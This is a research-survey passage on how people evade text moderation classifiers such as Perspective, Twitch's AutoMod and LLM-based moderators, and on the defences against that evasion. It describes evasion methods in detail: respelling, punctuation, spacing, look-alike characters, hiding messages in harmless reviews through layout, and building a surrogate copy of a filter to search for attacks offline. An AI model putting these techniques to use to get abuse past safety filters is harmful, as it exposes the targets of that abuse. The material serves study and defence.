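At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a published list of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Attack success rates measured a year apart may therefore come from different versions of the model.

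Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. Altering words after that point could not change the score.

One of Jigsaw's updates should have made misspellings less effective. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that reads text byte by byte instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary, which may not include misspelled words. They tested it on English news comments in which they had replaced letters with symbols that people could still read. The new model beat the existing Perspective and two other models at every level of alteration, though all four lost accuracy. But Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for only ten newly added languages. English stayed on the older system. Jigsaw planned to move it later, and outsiders who tested English comments after the launch could not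 easily tell which model had scored them.

That uncertainty may partly explain why reports conflict on whether Perspective has improved. Ye and colleagues found that it had learned some of the old misspellings, but *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 tests. *Not-in-Perspective* is about negation, however, so its finding may apply more to negated phrases such as "not an idiot" than to misspellings such as "idiiot".

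Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to settle the question or repeat the 2017 tests, TextBugger's, or the ones with ANTHRO. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, but those scores don't show how it would respond to alterations that nobody has tried yet. Testing those would require the model itself, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release.

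### Benchmark recipes against two live services

Attacks on Perspective did not get weaker as the service aged. Shen and colleagues (*HateBench*, 2025) ran several attack recipes against Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, using 120 hateful texts that language models had written and that both services had flagged as hateful. Three of the researchers then read a sample of the altered texts and judged whether each was still hateful towards the same group.

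| Attack | Success, Perspective | Still hateful | Queries | Success, OpenAI | Still hateful | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% | 76% | 126 | 73% | 88% | 100 |
| TextBugger | 85% | 85% | 194 | 83% | 89% | 137 |
| TextFooler | 97% | 73% | 329 | 97% | 93% | 222 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82% | 35% | 19 | 94% | 44% | 11 |

The paraphrases used the fewest queries but usually lost the hateful message. TextFooler sometimes lost it too, by replacing the name of the group under attack. When the researchers barred it from changing those names, it still succeeded 85% of the time against Perspective and 96% against OpenAI's service, and at least 95% of the sampled texts remained hateful. Those samples were small, with at most 30 texts for each attack and service.

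This is the best result for a benchmark recipe against a working filter, but language models wrote the test text. They tend to write in standard English, for which TextFooler has plenty of synonyms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the recipe would work on posts full of slang.

Both services accept text from outsiders, so an attacker could send hundreds of queries without posting anything. Shen and colleagues used Perspective's answers on about 7,300 texts to train a copy of it. The copy agreed with the original on roughly 95% of texts held back for testing, and an attacker could use it to search for attacks without sending Perspective more queries.

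Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and broadly confirmed its findings, though they thought bias in the datasets had slightly exaggerated the original results. They found OpenAI's newer moderation model only slightly more robust than the one it replaced, and they could not tell whether Perspective's model had changed between the two studies.

### What passed Twitch's filter without an attack

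In a test on the streaming platform Twitch, most hateful messages got past the filter unaltered, and an attack success rate would not count them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, the tool that lets streamers hold back unwanted chat messages. They opened their own channels, where nobody else would see the messages, and used three programs to post messages, record those that appeared in the chat, and collect those AutoMod stopped. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent about 300,000 messages, drawn mainly from four existing collections of hateful and harmless text.

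With the four filters for discrimination at their strictest setting, AutoMod or an earlier Twitch filter stopped 22% of the hateful messages. This overall rate depends on the mix of collections. The rate was 41% for messages that people had written to fool hate speech classifiers, 19% for real social media posts that every annotator had found offensive, and 6% to 7% for two collections of hate expressed indirectly.

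Some of those posts may have been offensive without being discriminatory, in which case the filters were not supposed to stop them. But the rate was little better when the researchers selected posts aimed at particular groups and switched on the matching filter. It ranged from 17% for race, ethnicity and religion to 32% for sexuality and gender.

AutoMod relied mostly on slurs to detect hateful messages. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words, according to a language model. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 missed messages, AutoMod blocked all of them. At the strictest setting, it also blocked 98.5% of a set of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people.

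For the spelling test, the researchers picked 50 offensive words and phrases by hand and had GPT-4o write sentences containing them. AutoMod stopped all 50 when they were spelled normally.

| Change to the offensive words | Stopped by AutoMod |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Respelled to sound the same | 42% |
| Spaces added | 22% |
| Punctuation added | 20% |
| Some letters hidden | 4% |
| Letters reversed | 0% |

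Reversed words are hard for people to read too, so the result in the last row is the least worrying. AutoMod also caught nearly every disguised form of a few very common slurs. The other results show that simple edits could get past a filter in daily use, without using the filter's scores or searching for effective changes. These edits are much closer to what people do on Reddit and Roblox than TextFooler's synonyms are.

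To see how much such edits matter overall, let m be the share of hateful messages that a filter misses unaltered, and s the success rate of an attack on the rest. The share that gets through when everybody uses the attack is

m + (1 − m) × s

AutoMod missed 81% of the unaltered real social media posts (m = 0.81). Added punctuation got past AutoMod 80% of the time, so if it worked equally well on the posts that AutoMod caught, the share missed would rise to about 96%. For a filter that misses only 5% of unaltered messages, the same attack would raise the share missed to 81%. An 80% success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate, which attack papers often leave out.

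Posts expressing contempt for a group can usually get past AutoMod by avoiding slurs, so hardly anyone needs an attack. But the spelling changes make a large difference for someone determined to use a particular slur.

The audit also found that AutoMod checks each message separately. It stopped the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones came between them, so it would probably miss a phrase that a user splits across several messages, as Roblox players do.

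*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found problems like Twitch's in five commercial moderation services, which it tested with more than five million queries. All five missed too much indirect hate and blocked too much speech that opposed hate or reclaimed slurs.

### Misspellings against language models

Large language models seem to handle misspelled abuse better than older filters. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 moderation systems on 249 harmful texts of at most ten words. Its "evasion rate" for each attack is the share of altered texts that a system failed to flag. This includes texts the system would have missed anyway, so the rate does not measure the effect of the attack alone. The table compares each system's evasion rate under TextBugger with its errors on unaltered texts. Those errors varied across five categories, such as insults and threats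 of violence.

| System | Unaltered texts missed, lowest to highest category | Missed after TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11% to 39% | 32.9% |
| Perspective | 6% to 38% | 32.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2% to 25% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 3% to 22% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0% to 11% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% to 8% | 5.2% |

In every row, the rate after the attack falls within the range for unaltered text. DeepWordBug and a version of TextFooler that uses look-alike characters gave nearly the same results as TextBugger. The simplest explanation is that the alterations did very little and that most of the "evasions" would have happened without them.

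That is hard to reconcile with *HateBench*, where TextBugger got 85% of recognised texts past Perspective. Shen and colleagues let the attack query Perspective itself, an average of 194 times per text, to find changes that worked. Yang and colleagues used much shorter texts, which leave fewer words to alter, and their attacks may not have adapted to each system in the same way. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a determined search could work against GPT-4o. They agree better with the test by Fillies and colleagues, in which most language models still recognised false claims about Covid after heavy respelling.

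Language models are not always accurate, however. ShieldGemma, a family of moderation models from Google, missed 62% of the altered texts in its two-billion-parameter version and 38% in its nine-billion-parameter version. Size and training seem to matter more than the type of model. Shukla and colleagues found something similar when they compared Twitch's AutoMod with general language models given only Twitch's published rules. AutoMod caught a smaller share of hateful messages.

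### Altered Chinese characters

Newer models still make mistakes when people change the shapes of characters. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese characters in 980 texts while keeping them recognisable to readers, and compared how 12 language models judged each text before and after. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent at the time, but their makers have since released stronger ones.

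Across 176,916 comparisons, the alterations raised the share of harmful texts that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of harmless texts they wrongly judged harmful by 4.7. Altering characters throughout a text raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. Changing only the words that mattered most to the verdict hurt accuracy more than changing only the words around them. Telling the models to expect disguised characters typically helped by one or two points.

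The models kept 75.7% of the decisions that had been correct on the original texts, but the attacks did less damage than this suggests. Two of the four labels were for harmful text, so a model that switched from "hostile" to "abusive" lost a correct decision but still recognised the harm. Overall accuracy fell by only five points, so the alterations also turned many wrong answers into right ones. Many of the decisions were probably close calls from the start. The human annotators also often disagreed about the labels before reviewing them together.

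Two people identified the original character behind 99% of the altered forms, although they saw each form by itself, not in a post. That is stronger evidence of readability than most attack papers offer. However, a program altered the texts by fixed rules and did not search for the most damaging change, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably have a larger effect than 6.1 points.

### Text that people see and filters don't

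The largest failures of current systems came when Yang and colleagues placed a short harmful message inside a harmless review and used layout and visual emphasis to make it stand out. A reader sees the message at a glance, but a text filter receives one long string of mostly harmless characters.

The attack was first tried once per message, with an arrangement of the text in which 92% of readers recognised the message. The ten systems with published results flagged at most 17% of these texts in any category. GPT-4o flagged less than 5%, though it had caught at least 89% of the plain messages in every category. With up to three attempts per message, detection fell below 1%, while more than 86% of readers still recognised the harmful content. This threat model is much more realistic than TextFooler's because the attacker needs very few tries and only has to learn whether each text was flagged.

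Part of the effect comes from the surrounding text alone. Perspective missed about 70% of the messages when the researchers mixed them into reviews without visual emphasis, and 99% when they added emphasis. Chen and colleagues had used harmless padding in ROCKET for the same reason, but in this attack the layout helps people find the message.

The recognition rates come from 250 people who had read a warning about harmful content and were looking for it. People scrolling quickly through a feed would probably notice less. False alarms were rare, since similar groups reported harmful content in only about 3% of entirely harmless texts. The method also suits abuse better than fake reviews, which have to look genuine. The researchers tested the messages on moderation systems but did not post them on a social network, and they give no evidence that people already use the method there.

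### What platforms use now

Platforms publish totals of the content they remove but little about the models they use to make those decisions. Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning, but doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to know what they are testing. According to Yang and colleagues, platforms usually run everything through an automatic filter first and pass uncertain cases to people. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports that platforms have cut moderation staff and loosened their rules since 2024, which would mean that the filter handles more of the decisions or that more posts stay up.

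Perspective's remaining customers have several possible replacements. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard model name always points to the latest version, so a test from one month may not apply to the next. Users can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and write instructions describing what the model should look for. Researchers can repeat a test on these models exactly if they know the version and the instructions, but a platform may use different instructions.

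The choice of test messages also affects the results. The Twitch spelling test used 50 phrases that the researchers expected to be sensitive, and *HateBench* used texts written by language models. Neither set is a random sample of what people post, so the results don't measure how much abuse usually gets through.

An outside test also usually ends with the filter's first decision, so it misses later reports from users, reviews by staff and, as practitioners point out, protections that don't read the text. Shukla and colleagues encountered one such protection when Twitch kept banning their chat programs, apparently as suspected fraud, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the audit. Moderators can also overrule the filter by releasing a message that AutoMod held or deleting one that it let through.

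## What practitioners and incident records say

Evidence of how often people try to get past a filter has to come from the people who run AI systems, from company logs and from records of past attacks, because testing the filter can only show what would get past it. Few of these sources deal specifically with text.

### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can do with their systems. The anonymous 43-question survey ran from April to July 2023 and did not single out text classifiers. Just over half the participants had models in production, and many worked in healthcare, cybersecurity or the car industry.

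Of the participants, 34.6% reported that outsiders had enough access for a black-box attack, and 4.1% reported enough access for a white-box attack. Another 7.4% let outsiders send inputs but not see any output, so an attacker would have to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring.

The table compares the number of queries outsiders could send with the number that published attacks need. The attack figures come from eleven papers on black-box evasion.

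| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most of the papers fall in a range of query limits that hardly any participants reported, but this mismatch matters less than it appears to in the table, because a system with no limit also allows 500 queries. TextFooler's average of 166 queries for a short film review would fit within the limits of 24% to 29% of participants' systems, and its average of 1,134 for a long one would fit within the limits of 17% to 24%. An attack that needed only a few queries could fit within the limits of about 45% of the systems.

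The survey does not cover whether the attacker sees confidence scores, which is the assumption that matters most for text attacks. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask about this but dropped the question because early testers found it too specific. The answers also cover only the channels that practitioners know about. Participants who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access, which suggests that many of the limits on access exist for business reasons and could also change for business reasons.

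According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, but practitioners worry most about stolen models and tampering with training data. Their worries are poor evidence that evasion is rare, since 24% of practitioners in one study the paper cites had not heard of any of the common kinds of attack.

### Attackers who guess

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, usually guesswork. Gradients, which guide many white-box attacks, are seldom worth the trouble. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that finding an adversarial example took fewer resources than building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious pattern for defenders to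 spot.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a screenshot of each page. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and sent human analysts 9,174 that it could not classify confidently. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples.

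The tricks in those 100 pages were simple. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They disguised words related to logging in on only six pages, for example by writing "Passwrd". Those six pages are the closest in the sample to a text attack.

Nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write in their conference slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The choice of sample also favours their conclusion. Analysts saw only the pages that left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed the most successful attacks, which are pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless.

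A second case study suggests that query counts are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, which returned a probability for each page. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries was two experts who submitted their last entry on day 42, though they had deliberately waited to see how others did. The contestant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished by day 12. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated the work and may have spent the least human effort. A program like TextFooler could therefore be the low-effort option for an attacker with unlimited free queries.

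### Eight alleged attacks in the real world

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews eight attacks that other sources had presented as real or practical. Most came from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the American research organisation MITRE maintains.

| Target | What happened | Confirmed malicious use? |
|---|---|---|
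| Proofpoint's spam filter | outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to design emails that fooled the original | no; they reported it to the company |
| Translation service | researchers copied a model by collecting its translations | no |
| Google's search engine | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | disputed |
| Cylance's malware detector | harmless strings made malicious files look safe | no; the finders reported it |
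| Chinese tax office | criminals used deepfakes to pass face recognition and stole $77 million | yes |
| Face recognition service | a badly configured server exposed its code and training data | no |
| Face recognition | researchers wore a hat with a printed pattern | no |
| Voice verification | researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | no |

Three of the eight cases involve text, but only the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter involves text evasion. The outsiders worked out how to copy the filter from data that the product attached to emails, so an attacker can sometimes learn more than a filter's owner intends. Raff and colleagues still consider the risk low because the attack did not affect other parts of the company's detection system.

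The review may understate text attacks because it left out cases in ATLAS that relied only on human effort. It found one confirmed crime in eight cases, and none involving text, but someone who types "!d10t" to get past a filter could not have appeared in it, however common the trick is.

Raff and colleagues also calculate when it pays to use a classifier that resists attacks, if resistance makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the normal classifier's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost. They assume that every attack fools the normal classifier and that all errors cost the same. The two classifiers then do equally well when

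z = A × p

If the normal classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the attack-resistant one is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, ignoring the extra cost of training it. The actual share of inputs that are attacks is hard to estimate, and a list of eight known cases gives almost no information about it.

### A platform is more than one classifier

Attack papers usually treat the classifier as the whole defence, but at Facebook it was the last of four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. One of them, David Freeman, worked for Facebook's parent company.

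| Layer | What it looks for | What it means for a text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | scripts and bots | stops rapid, repeated queries |
| Access | fake or stolen accounts | makes it harder to get accounts for testing |
| Activity | unusual patterns or rates of activity | limits how much one account can send |
| Application | forbidden content, such as hate speech or nudity | contains the kind of classifier that attack papers study |

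A program that posts 166 versions of one sentence would probably fail at the first layer. If it got further, its results would still be hard to interpret. A blocked user usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The response may be a ban, a removed post, a test to prove that the user is human, or nothing for a while, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The attacker may therefore never learn the classifier's decision, which decision-based attacks assume is visible.

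The layers also share information. If the access layer rates an account as suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, the activity layer may limit how often it can post. This limit hardly affects ordinary users but makes a long search for wording that evades detection much slower.

User reports are another check. A Facebook engineer's account of fighting spam describes constant monitoring of declined friend requests and reported messages. An abusive message has to be readable to hurt its target, so the target can also report it. But a report comes only after the message has done some harm, and there may be no report if everyone in a group approves of the abuse. Human reviewers usually see a post only if someone reports it or its score is uncertain.

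These protections work best against attackers who need to operate at scale. The engineering manager Jonathan Gross said at an event described by Facebook (2015) that attackers abandon campaigns that stop making money. Facebook therefore made developer accounts scarce and tried to detect spam sooner. Neither measure would do much to stop an angry person with a ten-year-old account who respells one insult. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be small in scale and come from real users. The text classifier is still the main automatic defence against that kind of abuse, so the failures that outside audits have found in moderation tools matter more there.

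Platforms also treat probing as a real problem. Freeman's earlier talk on fighting abuse with machine learning, *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, listed stopping adversaries from learning a company's classifiers as one of the challenges.

### Bots with rewritten tweets

The Facebook case study gives no figures for how much each layer stops. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) measures, on a small scale, what account history can add. It uses 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, of which people had labelled 1,045 as bots. One classifier used 12 features of the profile description and a single tweet, such as length and number of links. Another used 24 features of the account, including its age, number of followers and username structure.

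Katyal measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A program then rewrote every bot tweet in the test set so that its numbers of links, hashtags and mentions resembled those in human tweets. It also removed long runs of capitals and repeated punctuation.

| Classifier | Original tweets | Rewritten tweets |
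|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.842 | 0.785 |
| Account features | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 |

The account-based classifier's result could not have changed, because none of its features depend on the tweet. Those features were already so accurate that the text added little to the combined classifier. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the text features themselves with values drawn from human accounts. The text classifier's score fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing, while the combined classifier still scored 0.978.

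Neither test used a language model, and the text classifier only counted surface features, so the drop from 0.842 to 0.785 is weak evidence of how a modern classifier that reads the words would perform. The human accounts were also unusual because 46% were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, before anyone could buy verification. Separating bots from a more ordinary group of users would probably be harder. An attacker can also buy old accounts with a believable history, as Katyal points out. Because the method only detects bots, it would not help against a real person posting hate from a normal account.

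### What goes unrecorded

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. But these are researchers' terms, and a journalist writing about people who say "unalive" on TikTok would have no reason to use them.

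Few AI security incidents of any kind are on record. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and collected only 32 incidents, many of which resulted from ordinary lapses in security. According to the paper, published reports also omit so much about the company and its system that the attackers' motives are hard to study.

People who find a weakness may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The paper also cites an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their language software. They got little response, and most of the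 companies did not fix the problem at the time.

More recent records mostly describe a different kind of attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) plots incidents from an OECD monitor and finds that many involve language models and agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Attackers can hide instructions in text that an agent will read, for instance to make it reveal private data. These attacks also use text, but they aim to control the agent rather than to get a message past a filter.

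Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to attacks optimised against a model. To support this recent claim, they cite older evidence from Apruzzese's paper and the study of 32 incidents.

The lack of recorded text attacks is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. When an attack succeeds, the filter does not flag the post, and a moderator who later removes a post containing "stuupid" will probably log it as abuse, not as an attack on a classifier. The records better support the narrower claim that researchers and companies have yet to document large-scale use of optimised attacks such as TextFooler. Even with these attacks, the finished text may not reveal whether a person or a program chose the words.

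Random checks would be more informative than waiting for reports. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly have people label a random sample of a classifier's decisions, which would put an upper limit on p. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen posts that a filter had approved and found no disguised abuse, they could be 95% confident that it made up less than about 0.1% of approved posts. The reviewers would also need to know the current codes, since someone who has never seen "corn" used for "porn" would approve a post that used it too.

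## Whether defences built against benchmark attacks stop real ones

Developers often have to protect a filter against evasion before they have many real examples of it. One easy way is adversarial training, which means running an attack recipe on their own training texts, keeping the correct labels and training the filter on the results. If this also protects against alterations that the recipe would never produce, it matters much less that benchmark attacks are unrealistic.

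### Training on misspellings, testing on synonyms

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained DistilBERT on three collections: Rotten Tomatoes sentences, offensive and inoffensive tweets, and news items. They trained it for one round on unaltered text, then for four rounds on text altered by either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. They then tested it against two synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. The table shows how many of the altered texts the model classified correctly.

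| Collection | Attack in the test | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News items | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
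| News items | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings always helped, but the improvement was only 12% to 56% as large as the improvement from training on TextFooler. Against PWWS, which neither model had seen in training, it was about a third as large on the tweets and about half as large on the other two collections. Giving the model four times as many DeepWordBug examples did not close the gap.

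The "unrealistic" attack in the title is DeepWordBug, and the "realistic" ones are TextFooler and PWWS. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose these labels because synonym attacks are meant to respect the four limits that Morris and colleagues listed, and because a proofreading program flagged 87% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7% of TextFooler's. For social media, the labels should almost be reversed. People who evade filters often misspell words, and a proofreading program would also flag ordinary spellings such as "sooo" and "thinkin". Human readers often found that TextFooler had changed the meaning.

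The experiment shows that training on random misspellings gives limited protection against synonym substitutions. The researchers did not test whether training on TextFooler's synonym substitutions protects against the spellings people use, which would be more useful for a moderation team to know.

### Why botnets and malware gave different answers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two security problems, with opposite results. One problem was detecting botnets, networks of hijacked computers, from traffic statistics. The unrealistic attack, PGD, changed these statistics so freely that none of its examples could have come from real traffic. Training on these examples still raised accuracy against a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% to 100% on all three collections.

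The other problem was to detect malicious Windows programs. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program itself and checks that it still runs. Training on AIMED's examples raised accuracy against it from 76% to 95%. Training on three faster attacks, which alter only the numbers that describe a program, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The faster attacks are tempting because AIMED takes about 45 seconds per example, while PGD, one of the three, takes two thousandths of a second.

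To explain the difference, the researchers measured whether the two kinds of attack change the numbers the model works with in the same direction. A similarity of 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and 0.39 for malware, where the attacks that need less computation also made much smaller changes. Both botnet attacks relied most on the same feature, the amount of data sent from one port.

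The similarity in direction for text was about 0.9, as high as for botnets, yet the protection was only partial, so direction cannot be the whole explanation. TextFooler's altered texts were also more spread out than DeepWordBug's, about twice as much for offensive tweets, so training on DeepWordBug's texts probably failed to cover many of TextFooler's. This is a reasonable guess more than an established rule, because there were only three domains to compare. The practical advice to try a few artificial examples first is easier to accept, because in these tests adding more never made a method work if it had failed on a small scale.

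### Training on one kind of misspelling and meeting another

Training a classifier on one kind of misspelling can also leave it vulnerable to others. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered comments in nine ways, such as repeating letters, swapping them, replacing them with look-alikes, abbreviating phrases and surrounding the comment with distracting words. A BERT classifier trained on one kind of alteration did well on that kind but worse on almost all the others, and on many it did no better than guessing.

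Training the classifier on all nine kinds of trick together gave an average accuracy of 86%. But a platform meets new tricks one at a time, and when the researchers trained the classifier on one kind after another, it lost some of what it had learned and ended at 78%. Their system, ContiGuard, uses a large language model to suggest what an altered comment might mean, then gives that suggestion to the classifier along with the comment. With the tricks arriving in sequence, it reached 86%, or 82% without the language model.

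Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, the set of toxic comments with human-written spellings, which few defence studies have used. ContiGuard beat the 67% that Perspective had scored in the original study. It did better still when the researchers trained it on only about 20% to 60% of their artificial examples. They suggest that those examples were more extreme than what people write, so training on fewer of them prepared the classifier better for real spellings.

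These results are weak evidence about moderation. Ye and colleagues point out that every comment in NoisyHate is toxic, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. Training on altered abuse may teach a model to recognise disguised words, but it may also teach the model to distrust odd spelling, and NoisyHate can't be used to separate these effects.

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* reports that training on disguised toxic text improved detection of such text without hurting performance on undisguised text. This is encouraging, but performance on undisguised text doesn't show how well a detector handles harmless text with playful spelling.

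### Correcting the spelling first

Another approach repairs the text before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built a program that predicts the intended word from the first, last and inner letters of the word as typed, and from the rest of the sentence. The program ignores the order of the inner letters, so it treats "beautiful" and "beuatiful" as the same.

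The researchers trained the program on film reviews they had filled with misspellings, and gave it a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It could leave an unrecognised word unchanged, pass it to a second model with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or replace it with "a". The table shows how well BERT classified film review sentences when an attacker could try every allowed edit and keep the most damaging one.

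| Defence | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recogniser with second model | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training hardly helped because the test attacks altered words that the classifier had never seen misspelled. The word recogniser did much better, but the version that restored the most words was not the best defence. That version, which used the second model, got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that used "a".

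Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. If an attacker can misspell a word in n ways, and the classifier receives u different inputs after correction, sensitivity is the average of u/n. For BERT, it was 30% when the corrector passed unknown words through unchanged and 11% when it replaced them with "a". Lower sensitivity leaves the attacker fewer different inputs to try, which can matter more than correcting every word.

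Replacing unknown words with "a" works for film reviews because the rest of the sentence usually still shows the critic's opinion. In a post checked by an abuse filter, the unknown word may be the insult, so replacing a newly disguised slur with "a" removes the evidence of abuse and helps the writer evade the filter.

The recogniser also depends on assumptions that real evaders break. Pruthi and colleagues allowed edits only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because people can still read such words easily. But Ye and colleagues' examples of human spellings include "5tupid", which changes the first letter, and "a55", which is too short. Stretched words add many letters, and hyphens can break one word into several. Code words such as "corn" for "porn" are spelled correctly, so the recogniser has nothing to repair.

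### Undoing known character tricks

Some alterations are easier to reverse with fixed rules. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) presents a tool for this, the Adversarial Text Normalizer. The tool removes punctuation from inside words, rejoins spaced-out letters, and converts unusual Unicode characters to the ordinary letters they resemble. It also restores common toxic words from a list when punctuation marks hide their inner letters. The rules need no training, and a developer can add one as soon as a new trick appears.

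The researchers used a program to alter hateful and harmless statements, and tested five hate speech classifiers already trained on difficult examples written by people. The classifiers averaged 74.1 on unaltered text.

| Alteration | Average score before normalisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
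| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Extra spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |

Normalisation almost completely reversed the first three alterations but did little or nothing about the last four, which are closer to what people do. Punctuation and spaces were also among the edits that got most offensive words past Twitch's filter.

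Bitton and colleagues then asked a red team, security experts who act as attackers, to write hateful texts that would evade detection. They began with tricks they had seen online and later used the normaliser's code to find ways round it. Normalisation raised the average score on the resulting 98 texts only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many texts contained typing errors or keyboard look-alikes, which the rules did not cover, and some used stretched words or emoji. The sample is small, and some of the writers knew the rules, but this test was the only part of the study in which people chose the alterations. The paper's conclusion that the normaliser withstands adaptive attackers is hard to reconcile with a gain of less than two points.

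### What correction does to ordinary posts

A spelling corrector has to decide whether an unfamiliar word is a mistake. Many choose the replacement c for a written word w that gives the largest value of

P(c) × P(w | c)

where P(c) is how common the word c is, and P(w | c) is the chance that someone who meant c would type w. This works well when the writer meant a dictionary word. In informal text, the writer often meant exactly what is on the screen.

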